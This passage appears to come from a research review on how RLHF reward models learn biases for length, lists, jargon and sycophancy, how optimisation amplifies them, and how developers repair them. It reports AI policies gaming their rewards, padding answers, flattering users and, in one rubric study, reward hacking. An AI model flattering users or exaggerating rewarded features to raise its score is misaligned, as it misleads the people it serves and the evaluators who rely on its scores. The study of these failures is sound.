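Ranking models by s alone removes the estimated effect of style. GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini, two small models that had ranked above some much larger ones, dropped below most of the leading models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B rose. On difficult prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet moved up to tie for first place.

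The correction uses votes people had already cast, so it can't show that style caused them. It also removes credit for useful detail, as AlpacaEval's length correction does.

### The Llama 4 entry

In April 2025, Meta released Llama 4 Maverick and advertised an Arena score of 1417, which put it second in the ranking. The score came from an "experimental chat version" that Meta had optimised for conversation, not the version that the public could download. Users who compared the two noticed that the Arena version wrote long, chatty answers with many emoji.

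The organisers responded that Meta should have made it clearer that the entry was a custom model tuned to human preferences. They published more than 2,000 of its contests, with the answers and votes, and changed their rules to make future evaluations fairer and easier to reproduce. They also added the public version to the Arena, where it ranked 32nd.

The drop from second to 32nd can't be attributed to style alone, because the two versions may have differed in other ways and Meta did not publish how it tuned the experimental one. The organisers' early analysis pointed to style and tone as an important factor. With style control, the experimental version fell only to fifth, but the correction did not account for emoji or how friendly an answer sounded.

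## Did these features go with quality in the preference data?

Preference data record which of two answers a rater chose, but include no separate measure of how good either answer was. Biologists, by contrast, can check whether a gull's preference for large eggs is useful by hatching the eggs and weighing the chicks. *From Constitutions to Control* points out that the labels show which answer a rater preferred but not why. A choice may not even express a settled preference. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues argue in *Position* that people often construct preferences on the spot from contextual cues, and that this is common in judgments about values.

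### Three origins of a learned bias

A feature can predict raters' choices for at least three reasons. It may have tracked quality, as length does when a fuller explanation needs more words. Raters may have liked the feature itself, as people tend to like being told they are right. Or the feature may have accompanied the better answers by coincidence. If the strongest model in a dataset also writes the longest answers, length will predict the winner even if raters would have liked shorter answers from the same model just as much.

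Training rewards the feature in all three cases, and the difference shows only when the policy starts to exaggerate it. If length tracked quality, the raters were right to prefer it, and padding raises the reward model's score without fooling people. If raters liked flattery for its own sake, the reward model learned their taste correctly, and people lose out. If the feature merely accompanied good answers, the raters were responding to something else, and the reward model learned to reward the wrong feature. A feature that raters liked but that had no connection with quality fails the first condition for a supernormal stimulus. The other two cases meet it, although a coincidental link with quality may disappear when a different model writes the answers.

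*What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) reports what looks like a coincidence of this kind. For each of seven preference datasets, the team trained a small network to describe how the two answers in a pair differ, using a few of 32 possible features. A language model put each feature into words, and the team estimated how much each one changed an answer's chance of winning, with length held constant. In Community Alignment, a dataset of conversations about values, an emphasis on environmental sustainability lowered the win rate by 34 percentage points. Three-quarters of the raters placed themselves in the political centre or on the left, so hostility to environmentalism is an unlikely explanation. The team concluded from the examples that the answers had brought up sustainability where it was irrelevant. A reward model trained on these labels could learn to penalise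 answers that mention sustainability even when it is relevant.

Writing style may work the same way. Tests by Fein and colleagues suggest that reward models may favour text resembling the output of Llama, Qwen and Gemma models, whose answers are common in popular preference datasets.

### Testing one feature at a time

One way to help separate these origins is to change a single feature of an answer and see which version people and models prefer. Bharadwaj and colleagues did this for length, structure (such as lists), jargon, sycophancy and vagueness.

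They used 100 questions for each feature. The questions for length, structure and jargon came from Chatbot Arena. The sycophancy questions each expressed an opinion, such as "Isn't modern art just lazy compared to classical techniques?", and the vagueness questions were about research on language technology. GPT-4o answered each question, rewrote its answer to exaggerate the feature, then rewrote that version to remove it. The researchers compared the two rewrites. Rewriting tends to change small things besides its target, and comparing two rewrites puts such changes on both sides. *RATE* (2024), which introduced the method, found that comparing a single rewrite with the original gave significantly different estimates.

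Three people judged each pair, with the option of calling it a tie, and the majority decided. Crowd workers judged the pairs for four of the features. The vagueness questions required expertise, so three of the paper's authors judged those.

Bharadwaj's team report two measures. Skew is the share of pairs in which an evaluator prefers the exaggerated version, and miscalibration is the share in which a model's choice differs from the human majority's. A model can match people's skew and still be badly miscalibrated. If people prefer the flattering answer in 50 pairs out of 100 and a model prefers it in the other 50, both have a skew of 50%, but the model's miscalibration is 100%.

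The team tested four reward models, with 2 to 27 billion parameters, and three language-model judges: GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

| Feature | People | Reward models |
|---|---|---|
| Structure | about 90% | 89.5% |
| Sycophancy | about 50% | slightly lower than people |
| Length | 33.7% | 60.1% |
| Jargon | 20.9% | 47.5% |
| Vagueness | much lower than the models | about 61% |

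*Share of pairs in which the evaluator preferred the exaggerated version.*

The reward models matched people's preferences on structure but preferred padded answers nearly twice as often as people did. They were close to indifferent to jargon, which people disliked. The judges also disagreed with people on length and vagueness, and they preferred the sycophantic answer in roughly 75–85% of pairs.

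Miscalibration averaged 39.4% for the reward models, ranging from 12.6% on structure to more than 50% on jargon and vagueness. These figures are hard to interpret because the human judges often disagreed. The paper's agreement score counts a unanimous verdict as 1 and a two-to-one split as two-thirds. Three judges tossing coins would be unanimous a quarter of the time and score 75%. The crowd workers scored 71.9% on length and 74.1% on sycophancy. The option of a tie lowers these scores a little, but the majority verdict on any single pair was still not much more reliable than chance, so a model that disagreed with it was not necessarily wrong.

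Skew is more reliable because it averages over all the pairs. The human figure for length is 30 of the 89 pairs that had a clear majority, so its margin of error is about 10 points, much less than the 26-point gap between people and reward models. The small difference on sycophancy is well within that margin.

Some pairs also differed in more than the intended feature. The paper's example of a vague answer comes in labelled points, so part of the models' preference for vagueness may be a preference for structure. The instructions for the sycophantic rewrites told GPT-4o not to be "over the top", so the test covers mild agreement, not the kind of flattery that led OpenAI to withdraw a model update in 2025.

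### Who labelled the training data?

Bharadwaj and colleagues looked for the same features in the Skywork collection, the preference data used to train all four reward models. In a sample of 2,500 pairs, when only one answer was structured, it was preferred 65.5% of the time. When only one contained jargon, it was preferred 54.4% of the time. On the rewritten pairs, the features had an average correlation of +0.36 with a strong reward model's choices and −0.12 with people's choices. The researchers conclude that reward models may amplify slight imbalances in their training data into much stronger preferences.

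The difference in sign matters more here than the difference in size. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a win rate of 54.4% corresponds to a score lead of about 0.18 points for jargon. A reward model that has learned exactly this lead will always choose the answer with jargon when two answers are otherwise identical, because it picks the higher score however small the gap. A strong correlation between a feature and the model's choices therefore doesn't show that the model gives the feature too much weight.

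Most of the training labels came from AI, although the paper describes them as human choices. *Skywork-Reward* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) lists who labelled each part of the collection's first version, but Bharadwaj's reward models used a later one.

| Labeller | Pairs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM, a reward model | 59,539 | 73% |
| GPT-4 | 8,504 | 10% |
| People | 13,930 | 17% |

Almost half of the human-labelled pairs come from a safety dataset, in which a refusal is preferred if the request is harmful and rejected if the request is harmless. In the remaining 7,221 human-labelled pairs, about 9% of the total, people rated how helpful the answers were.

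AI also had a large influence on ArmoRM's own preferences. *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* describes how ArmoRM's developers started from an earlier reward model by Hanze Dong and his co-authors. Dong's team had assembled about 700,000 preference pairs, and Liu and colleagues note that more than half of the labels came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The 65.5% for structure therefore mostly reflects preferences that ArmoRM inherited from the earlier model. It can't show whether people liked structured answers or whether those answers were better.

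### Length

Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, divide an answer's quality into desirability and information mass. Desirability covers traits such as correctness and consistency, which don't depend on length. Information mass is the amount of information in the answer, which usually grows with length. To separate the two, they had GPT-4 write several kinds of answer to the AlpacaEval questions and compared each kind with GPT-4's normal answers.

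Repeating the normal answer three times made it longer without adding information, and GPT-4, as judge, preferred the single copy more often than not. Answers full of broad, unrelated detail also did much worse than normal ones. But when answers were longer because they covered the question more thoroughly, both GPT-4 and people preferred the longer answers.

| Answer | GPT-4 prefers it to the normal answer | People prefer it to the normal answer | People prefer it to an answer of similar length |
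|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 16.0% | 10.8% | 29.6% |
| Detailed | 65.8% | 61.6% | 56.0% |

AlpacaEval's statistical correction for length gave the concise answers a win rate of 35.2%, more than three times their win rate with people. This supports the objection that the correction also removes credit for useful detail.

Hu and colleagues measure information by conditional entropy, roughly how unpredictable the text is given the question. This is crude because irrelevant remarks are unpredictable too. The human votes are more persuasive evidence because they don't depend on this measure.

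People preferred the longer answers in Hu's study, where the team had asked for comprehensive coverage. They preferred the shorter ones in Bharadwaj's, where the team had told GPT-4o to make the answer longer and change nothing else. People apparently like extra words that add information and dislike those that don't, as one would expect if longer answers had tended to be better in the preference data. The reward models scored the longer version higher in 60.1% of Bharadwaj's pairs, an error the human raters mostly avoided.

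The source of these reward models' preference for padding is less clear. In the Skywork sample, length correlated with the preferred answer about as strongly as it did with people's choices on the rewritten pairs, where people usually chose the shorter version, so the labels as a whole did not favour length. The bias could have come from the chatbots that developers built the reward models on, or from a minority of easily learned pairs like those Singhal's team identified.

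Recent human votes don't favour length either. Prolific's *The State of HUMAINE* analyses about 50,000 votes cast up to June 2026 by British and American users, who talked to two anonymous models about a subject of their choice and picked the better one. The more verbose model was slightly less likely to win.

### Lists and headers

Reward models have learned people's preference for structured answers. In Bharadwaj's test, both people and reward models chose the structured version about nine times out of ten. Movva and colleagues found a preference for structured formatting over prose across their datasets, even with length held constant. In Community Alignment, writing in paragraphs instead of bullet points lowered an answer's win rate by 48 points. In Chatbot Arena votes, Markdown formatting such as headings, lists and bold raised the win rate by 19 points.

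Model strength may explain some of the Arena figure. The Arena's own style control, which accounts for length and the strength of the two models, gives headers, bold text and lists very small weights. Movva's team controlled for length but not for which model wrote the answer. If stronger models use more Markdown, part of their success will look like a preference for formatting. The two analyses cover different votes and use different scales, so this remains a guess. It can't explain Bharadwaj's result, because GPT-4o wrote both versions of every answer.

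Not all raters prefer lists. Raters disagreed more about lists versus paragraphs than about any other feature in Community Alignment, and Movva's team estimate that 18% of them prefer paragraphs. A reward model that gives each answer a single score for all readers will favor lists even for people who prefer paragraphs.

People therefore seem to like structure for its own sake, but they may like it because it helps them read, in which case structure does track quality. Any mistake would be the reader's, in taking a tidy answer for a good one. Testing this would require measuring what people understood or remembered from each version, which neither study did.

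### Confident wording and jargon

Movva's results on confidence vary by dataset. Expressing uncertainty or deflecting the question lowered an answer's win rate by 14 points in Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, and being definitive and unqualified raised it by 8 points in the Reddit data. But in PRISM, where researchers encouraged people to discuss contentious subjects such as abortion, asserting definitive opinions lowered the win rate by 8 points, and people preferred a neutral tone.

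In the Anthropic data, the feature covers both honest doubt and failure to answer. Raters had good reason to reject an assistant that only expressed confusion or asked the user what they meant. Movva and colleagues warn that a reward model could learn from this to penalise uncertainty of any kind, which would fit the penalty for hedging in Fein's tests. Directness did go with quality here, but the reward model applies that preference too broadly.

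But Movva's team removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as maths and coding problems, so their analysis can't show whether confident answers were right more often. Hosking's experiment addressed this more directly and found that crowd workers missed most of the errors in assertive text. The evidence suggests that confident wording misleads both raters and reward models.

Jargon can be a useful cue in one setting and not in another. Answers with jargon won slightly more than half the time in the Skywork sample, but people rejected the jargon-heavy version of an answer in about four out of five of Bharadwaj's pairs. Half of the pairs that ArmoRM labelled were maths problems, and another 14% were about programming. Good answers to such questions use technical terms, whereas Bharadwaj's test used ordinary one-sentence questions from Chatbot Arena. Most of the labellers were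 not people, so they may also have favoured jargon itself. Either way, the reward models did not learn that people dislike jargon in ordinary answers.

### Agreement and praise

Agreement must sometimes have tracked quality, though the regression by Sharma's team hints that raters also liked it for itself.

How much people like sycophancy seems to depend on whose opinion is at stake. Bharadwaj's crowd workers read answers to somebody else's opinion and chose the sycophantic version about half the time. In experiments by Cheng's team, people rated replies about their own disputes, real or imagined, higher when the replies took their side. The community also matters. In Community Alignment, answers that framed things optimistically and left out criticism gained 12 points, while Reddit users preferred a critical stance.

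Prolific's votes help to separate a liking for sycophancy from coincidence, because people judged their own conversations and the data include the models' names. A language model scored each conversation for sycophancy. When Prolific pooled all the votes, an advantage of one standard deviation in sycophancy multiplied the odds of winning by 1.33, which turns an even contest into a 57% chance. After Prolific controlled for the overall strength of the two models, the multiplier fell to 1.12, or a 53% chance, so more than half of the apparent preference came from differences between models. The drop implies that the more successful models also scored higher for sycophancy. Prolific attributes it instead to weak models that happen to be sycophantic, but these would have lowered the pooled figure.

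An ordinary reward model's input doesn't include which model wrote an answer, so training on these votes would teach it the larger, pooled effect, which is a small human liking for flattery made larger by a coincidence. Prolific found that achieving the user's goal had a larger effect than flattery, with a multiplier of 1.28 after the same control.

On this evidence, flattery misleads human raters, and reward models mostly reproduce their bias. Language-model judges chose the sycophantic answer far more often than people did, so developers who replace human raters with such judges may increase the bias.

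Sycophancy can also spread through preference data in which nobody favoured it. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) traces sycophancy in OLMo 3 7B to its preference training, and finds that the trait passes from a teacher model through neutral examples. Removing up to 60,000 of the examples that seemed most responsible had little effect, although the same method worked for other unwanted behaviours. Choosing the most sycophantic examples didn't make models meaningfully more sycophantic either, although it did with a more ordinary preference dataset. When sycophancy spreads through neutral examples, the preferred answers need not contain any visible agreement or praise, so they may contain no cue for a policy to exaggerate.

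## Why does optimisation push a rewarded feature so far?

Optimisation can make a rewarded feature more common or more extreme. A chatbot that used lists in a fifth of its answers may start using them in most, without making any list longer. It may also write longer answers than any the raters compared. Only the longer answers resemble a supernormal stimulus such as a giant egg, which has to exaggerate a cue beyond the range in which the response to it formed.

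### More common

The exact solution of the RLHF objective weights each answer by e^(r/β). In the Skywork sample, structured answers won 65.5% of comparisons with unstructured ones. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, that win rate corresponds to a score lead of ln(0.655/0.345), or about 0.64 points.

Suppose the starting model structures 20% of its answers, and structured answers score 0.64 points higher than the rest. The odds of a structured answer are then 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. With β = 0.2, training multiplies these odds by e^(0.64/0.2), about 25, and the share of structured answers rises to about 86%.

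| β | Odds multiplied by | Share of structured answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 20% |
| 1 | 1.9 | 32% |
| 0.5 | 3.6 | 47% |
| 0.2 | 25 | 86% |
| 0.1 | about 600 | 99% |

*An illustration. The starting share and the values of β are invented.*

Raters picked the structured answer about two times in three, but the policy trained on their choices structures nearly nine answers in ten. These answers need not be more heavily structured than before, because training raises the probability of every structured answer by the same factor. An answer with three bullet points stays as likely as it was relative to one with thirty. Once every answer has some structure, adding more does not increase the reward.

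### More extreme

Optimisation pushes a feature to an extreme when the reward keeps rising as the feature increases. Suppose the starting model's answer lengths follow a bell curve with a mean of 200 words and a standard deviation of 80. Raters compare these answers, and the reward model learns to add 0.005 points per word. An answer 100 words longer than another then scores 0.5 points more, which corresponds to winning 62% of comparisons.

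Multiplying a bell curve by an exponential produces another bell curve of the same width, with its centre moved by

0.005 × 80² / β = 32/β words.

With β = 1, the average answer grows by 32 words. With β = 0.1, it grows by 320 words to 520, four standard deviations above the starting mean. Only about one in 30,000 of the original answers was at least that long.

Now suppose that true quality equals −0.000025 × (length − 300)², which peaks at 300 words. At 200 words, an extra word raises both quality and the reward by 0.005 points.

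| β | Average length | Gain in reward | Gain in true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 232 words | 0.16 | 0.13 |
| 0.5 | 264 | 0.32 | 0.22 |
| 0.32 | 300 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.2 | 360 | 0.80 | 0.16 |
| 0.16 | 400 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 520 | 1.60 | −0.96 |

*An illustration with invented numbers.*

Reward and quality rise together until the average answer reaches 300 words. Quality then falls while the reward keeps rising, and beyond 400 words the policy is worse than the model it started from. This can happen even if the raters made no mistakes. About 89% of the original answers were shorter than 300 words, and in that range longer answers were better, so the comparisons contained little evidence that quality falls beyond that length.

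Average length can rise without many answers becoming extreme. With β = 1, the share of answers over 360 words rises only from 2.3% to 5.5%, and most of the increase in the average comes from ordinary long answers becoming more common. With β = 0.1, the share rises to 98%. Lamparth and colleagues' statement that RLHF "dramatically amplifies" a slight length skew in preference data fits both cases.

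The clearest evidence of exaggeration comes from Park and colleagues, whose DPO policies wrote many answers with lengths well outside the usual range in the data. Most studies of formatting and sycophancy count the answers that contain the feature but don't measure how much of it each answer contains.

### Which traits spread?

Shapira and colleagues proved a rule for how much any trait changes under optimisation. Let g measure the trait in an answer, for example by counting its words, or by giving 1 to an answer that agrees with the user and 0 to one that doesn't. Then

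change in the average of g = Cov(g, e^(r/β)) / Z,

where Z is the average of e^(r/β), and both it and the covariance refer to the starting model's answers to a given prompt. The covariance is positive when answers with more of the trait tend to have larger values of e^(r/β). The trait doesn't have to cause the high score. If it merely accompanies something the reward model likes, it spreads too.

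For a trait that an answer either has or lacks, the rule becomes

change in share = p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z.

Here p is the share of the starting model's answers that have the trait, and m₁ and m₀ are the averages of e^(r/β) among answers with and without it. In the example of structured answers, p is 0.2, m₁ is about 25 times m₀, and the formula gives the same increase of 66 percentage points.

The factor p(1 − p) is small when the starting model almost never agrees with false beliefs. Shapira's team conclude that a model confident in its own knowledge is effectively safe from amplification, but this is true only if optimisation is moderate. As β falls, m₁ can grow large enough to outweigh a tiny p. In the earlier example about exercise, the flattering answer started out 1,000 times less likely than the plain one but ended up in about 96% of replies.

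When optimisation is weak, e^(r/β) is close to 1 + r/β, so a trait becomes more common if answers that have it score higher on average than answers that lack it. For a measured trait such as length, the average changes by Cov(length, r)/β, which is again 32/β words in the example above.

Strong optimisation depends on the highest scores rather than the average. A counterexample in the paper shows how this can reverse the result. Suppose half of the starting model's answers agree with a user's mistake, and each of these scores 1. The other half correct the mistake and score 0, except for one in a hundred of these corrections, which scores 5. Corrections average only 0.05, so weak optimisation favours agreement, which rises to 60% at β = 2. Under stronger optimisation, at β = 0.5, the few high-scoring corrections dominate and agreement falls to 3%. In the same way, a few extremely high-scoring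 flattering answers can dominate even when flattery scores badly on average, and a test that compares average scores could miss them.

Best-of-N sampling follows a similar rule:

change in the average of g = N × Cov(g, U^(N−1)),

where U is the share of the starting model's answers that score no higher than the one in question. The method multiplies each answer's probability by N × U^(N−1). With N = 16, an answer at the 99th percentile becomes about 14 times as likely, and a median answer about 2,000 times less likely.

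Picking the best of N sampled answers can make any answer at most N times as likely. With 16 samples, a trait found in one answer in a thousand can therefore appear in at most 1.6% of the picked answers. Training has no such limit. In the length example, the longest of 16 answers would average about 341 words, while training at β = 0.1 reaches 520.

### From rater bias to a gap in reward

Agreement can score higher on average only if something in the preference data favours it. Shapira and colleagues trace this to comparisons in which one answer agrees with the user's mistake and the other corrects it. They average, over these pairs, the log odds that raters prefer the agreeing answer. If the Bradley–Terry formula describes the raters exactly and the data are unlimited, this average equals the gap in mean reward between agreeing and correcting answers. If the formula fits only roughly, a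 strong enough bias towards agreement still produces a gap in the same direction.

The average log odds can be negative even when the win rate is above 50%. Suppose the agreeing answer has a 60% chance of winning in nine pairs out of ten and a 1% chance in the tenth. It wins 54% of comparisons, but its average log odds are slightly negative, so the reward model gives agreement a lower score on average. This also affects the 0.64-point lead for structured answers, which assumes that structure gives the same advantage in every comparison.

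Shapira's team conjecture, but didn't test, that the bias is stronger when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, because that person is more likely to hold the mistaken belief. Cheng's experiments give this some support, since people rated replies higher when the replies took their side, but those replies were about personal conflicts, not factual errors.

The team tested how often reward models favour agreement, using questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a correct one. In one, the user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise and guesses that it can. For each question, language models wrote 64 replies when told to support the user and 64 when told to be accurate. Three open reward models trained on human preferences then scored the replies.

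The agreeing replies had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions, and the corrections scored at least as high on the rest, so these reward models favoured accuracy more often than agreement. The two instructions may also have produced replies in different styles, and the researchers didn't control for length or sentiment, so some of the measured preference for agreement could be a preference for an encouraging or assertive tone.

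Next, they split the questions by whether agreement or correction scored higher, and applied best-of-N sampling to a different language model. As N increased, sycophancy rose on the questions where agreement scored higher and fell on the others, as the theory predicts. This is a fairly weak test, because the same reward model sorted the questions and chose the answers. But it shows that the scores of one model's replies can predict how optimisation will change another's. It may also help explain why misattributions moved in opposite directions in the two procedures Sharma's team compared, since the direction of the change depends on the prompts and the starting model.

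### Two curves

In the length example, reward and quality diverge at 300 words by definition. Gao and colleagues made the first careful measurements of where they diverge in practice. Asking people to judge enough answers would have been expensive, so the team replaced human raters with a 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 comparisons, which the team used to train smaller proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a policy against each proxy and scored the policy's answers with the gold model.

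The proxy score kept rising. The gold score rose at first, reached a peak and then fell. The team described the gold score as a function of d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model:

- best-of-N sampling: d(a − b·d)
- reinforcement learning: d(a − b·log d)

Here a describes the early gain, and b describes how quickly it turns into a loss. With best-of-N sampling, the peak is at d = a/(2b). Quality in the length example happens to follow this formula exactly, with a ≈ 0.57 and b = 0.32, while its reward rises in a straight line with d. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using data up to N = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to N = 60,000.

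Larger proxies had a smaller b, so the gold score began to fall later in optimisation. More preference data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies were barely better than chance. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence.

A KL penalty worked like stopping training early. A larger β kept the policy closer to its starting point, where the gold score had not yet begun to fall, but it did not improve the gold score at any given distance from that point. Gao's team warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

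Random error in the proxy can't easily explain the fall in true quality. Suppose a proxy equals true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise with the same variance. On average, true quality then rises by half a point for every point gained on the proxy, so optimisation helps less than the proxy suggests but never makes the answers worse. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute most of the decline to answers outside the range of the proxy's training data, where its score no longer tracks quality.

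That explanation fits the second condition for a supernormal stimulus, but the experiment didn't identify which features had gone out of range. It also left out the errors that human raters make. If the gold model rewarded length too much, extra words would have counted as a real improvement.

A test with human preference data has a similar limitation. Lambert describes how Yuntao Bai and his co-authors split a preference dataset in half in 2022, trained a reward model on each half, then optimised a policy against one model and checked it with the other. After about 150,000 training samples, gains on the first reward model stopped carrying over to the second. But a bias in both halves of the data, such as a preference for longer answers, would raise both scores and go unnoticed.

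### Later measurements

Policies trained with DPO and related methods show the same rise and fall. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) measured quality by win rates judged by GPT-4 and found that Gao's formula for reinforcement learning fitted them well, with half the error of a quadratic curve. Smaller models extrapolated more strongly from simple features such as length. GPT-4 itself tends to score longer answers higher, so these win rates may understate the harm from excessive length.

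In the experiments by Aouad and colleagues, the peak gold score rose with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, as their theory predicts. Between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, a 500-fold increase in data, that square root grows by only about 40%. The pattern held when the team added noise that changed a third of the labels. However, they selected or reweighted answers from a fixed model without training a policy, so their results provide little evidence about answers that model would never produce.

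Collecting new comparisons during training should help more than collecting them all at the start. Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting the same total distance d into k rounds, each with a new reward model, would raise the final gold score by b·d·log k. They assume that a and b stay the same and that the distances add up, but did not test these assumptions over several rounds.

New comparisons after the first round can help correct a reward for excessive length, because raters see the policy's new, longer answers and can reject the ones that are too long. In Staddon's terms, the new data supply the errors on the other side that were missing before. Repeated rounds don't help in this way if nobody updates the evaluator, as in the three-round DPO experiment by Zhang and colleagues.

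### Does the score keep rising?

How extreme an answer becomes depends on how much reward each additional unit of the feature adds. In the length example, every word adds the same amount, however long the answer already is. Real reward models may stop adding points at some length, or start to subtract them.

Correlations don't show where this happens. *Loose lips sink ships* (2023) scored 4,000 answers with a reward model trained on Anthropic's preference data and found a strong correlation between length and reward. *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (Huang, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) examined 33 reward models and found that this correlation averaged 0.29, ignoring its sign because some models preferred shorter answers. A correlation of that size could arise whether reward rises slowly and steadily with length or rises steeply and then levels off.

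Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, studied how reward varies with length. They trained reward models on 30,000 of Anthropic's comparisons, then trained a small network, which could fit a curve of almost any shape, to predict the reward from an answer's length alone. The reward rose in nearly a straight line up to about 100 tokens. Beyond that the curve was much flatter, and in some cases it fell slightly. The winning answers in the Anthropic dialogues that Park's team used averaged about 80 tokens, so the curve flattens not far above the typical length.

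The policy changes much less if the reward levels off. Suppose the reward in the length example stops rising at 300 words. All longer answers then score the same and keep their original proportions relative to one another, so the average can't exceed about 338 words, however small β becomes. Under these conditions, optimisation only makes the rewarded feature more common, so almost all answers become long but giant ones aren't favoured over other long ones.

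However, policies don't always stop lengthening their answers where the curve flattens. When Zhao and colleagues used reward models without any correction for length to choose the best of eight answers, the chosen answers averaged 148 tokens for a Qwen model and 179 for a Gemma model. When they used the same reward models to label pairs for DPO, the trained policies' answers averaged 254 and 267 tokens on the same test questions. One possible reason is that a DPO label records only which answer won, not by how much, so the policy can learn to keep adding words even when the extra length barely raised the winner's reward.

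The fitted curve is also limited evidence about extreme answers because it compares answers to different questions, some of which need more words. Long answers may also be better or worse for reasons unrelated to length. Lengthening the same answer avoids this problem, but the results then depend on the added text. For example, when Fein and colleagues padded correct mathematical solutions, the newer reward models became less likely to score them above wrong ones.

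Length looks more like intensity than wavelength, the two kinds of feature that Ghirlanda and Enquist distinguish in animals, because a longer answer contains more of everything. One might therefore expect the response to keep rising with length. Zhao's curve is closer to the response of Ross-Smith's gull chicks to white stripes, which levelled off after three stripes. The newer reward models' response to padded mathematics is more like the chicks' response to needles, which was strongest at an intermediate thickness.

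These comparisons are loose, since a reward model has no receptors and its curve depends on its training data. Confidence ratings may be a better match for an open-ended response. In the experiment by Leng and colleagues, PPO pushed the ratings almost to the maximum the scale allowed.

A reward can also be open-ended by design. Some developers replace the reward model with a rubric, a checklist of points that a good answer should satisfy. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) followed a policy at eight stages of such training. The policy's answers grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters as it satisfied more of the items that require something to be present. Satisfying those items correlated strongly with length, but satisfying items that require something to be absent had essentially no correlation with it. This doesn't prove that the rubric caused the growth. But a checklist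 that mostly rewards including things puts little limit on how much a policy adds, and each added claim may introduce an error.

Ross-Smith's experiment with needles suggests a more direct test for reward models. Researchers could lengthen a single answer in small steps without adding information, and record its score at each length. They would need to continue well past the longest answers in the preference data.

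## What happens when one feature is removed from the reward?

Ross-Smith found out which parts of the red rod mattered by leaving them out one at a time. Developers who repair a biased reward do something similar when they remove one feature from it and see how the answers change. This also helps show what the reward model was responding to.

### Charging for length

The simplest repair subtracts a fixed charge for every token:

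new reward = r − α × number of tokens.

Shapira and colleagues derive a comparable penalty for agreeing with users' mistakes.

If a reward model adds 0.005 points per word, a penalty of 0.005 points per word cancels the bonus exactly. A smaller penalty leaves some of it, and a larger one makes the policy favour short answers. No single per-word penalty can cancel a bonus that rises steeply with length and then flattens, so Zhao et al. and Huang et al. instead fit a curve to the relation between length and reward and correct for that.

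*ODIN* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) tested a fixed penalty for length by comparing policies whose answers had the same average length, so that a judge's preference for long answers could not decide the result. The length penalty improved the answers at a given length. A stronger KL penalty also kept answers short, but mostly by keeping the policy close to its starting model, and the answers won less often.

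### Separate outputs for length and quality

*ODIN*'s own repair changes the reward model. Chen's team made the last layer output two numbers instead of one, Q for quality and L for length, and trained the sum Q + L to predict the raters' choices. They added a second training penalty:

|correlation of Q with length| − correlation of L with length.

This reaches its minimum of −1 when Q is unrelated to length and L rises exactly in line with length. The team then discarded L and trained the policy on Q alone.

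Q had almost no correlation with length. At the same answer length, policies trained on Q beat policies trained on the ordinary reward, even when the ordinary reward came with a length penalty and more tuning. The reward model had therefore learned something useful besides length. But discarding L assumes that length never matters to the person asking.

### When raters chose the longer answer

Bu, Huo and colleagues dispute that assumption in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency* (2025). They argue that a request to explain something "like I'm five" invites a long answer, while a question about what makes garlic spicy needs a short one. They trained several reward models on the WebGPT comparisons and counted errors separately for pairs where raters chose the longer answer and pairs where they chose the shorter one.

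| Reward model | Overall accuracy | Errors when raters chose the longer answer | Errors when raters chose the shorter answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 62.2% | 19.5% | 64.2% |
| Trained on length-balanced data | 59.1% | 44.3% | 37.2% |
| *ODIN* | 57.9% | 45.1% | 39.1% |
| Adaptive | 63.2% | 30.5% | 46.6% |

Both established repairs more than doubled the errors on pairs where people preferred the longer answer. Some increase was inevitable, because a reward model that always picked the longer answer would make no errors on those pairs. The fall in overall accuracy is better evidence that the repairs removed something useful along with the bias.

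Bu's own proposal, the adaptive reward model, keeps both outputs and adds a third, computed from the prompt alone, that sets how much weight length gets. The team ran five tests covering three datasets and three base models. The adaptive model was more accurate than the other two repairs in all five, but more accurate than the ordinary reward model in only two.

GPT-4o compared each PPO-trained policy's answers with those of the policy trained on the ordinary reward, which averaged 261 tokens. The policy from balanced data averaged 125 tokens, fewer than before training, and won 25% of comparisons while losing 45%. The *ODIN* policy averaged 206 tokens and won about as often as it lost. The adaptive version averaged 228 tokens, winning 37% and losing 28%. GPT-4o may favour detail, but that can't explain why the adaptive policy beat one that wrote longer answers.

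### Training on counterexamples

Developers can also change the preference data. Bharadwaj and colleagues took pairs from the Skywork collection in which neither answer showed a given feature, such as jargon. They had GPT-4o rewrite the rejected answer to exaggerate the feature, and kept the preferred answer as the winner. They then trained the reward models further on a mix of these new pairs and ordinary ones from Chatbot Arena. The new pairs provide the examples of excess that, by Staddon's argument, are needed in training.

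The reward models' average rate of disagreement with the human majority fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. The average gap between how often people and reward models chose the exaggerated answer fell from 20.5 to 10.0 points. Scores on RewardBench hardly changed.

| Feature | Change in disagreement with people (points) |
|---|---|
| Vagueness | −22.8 |
| Jargon | −17.1 |
| Length | −3.4 |
| Sycophancy | +3.8 (from 40.6% to 44.4%) |
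| Structure | +4.7 (from 12.6% to 17.3%) |

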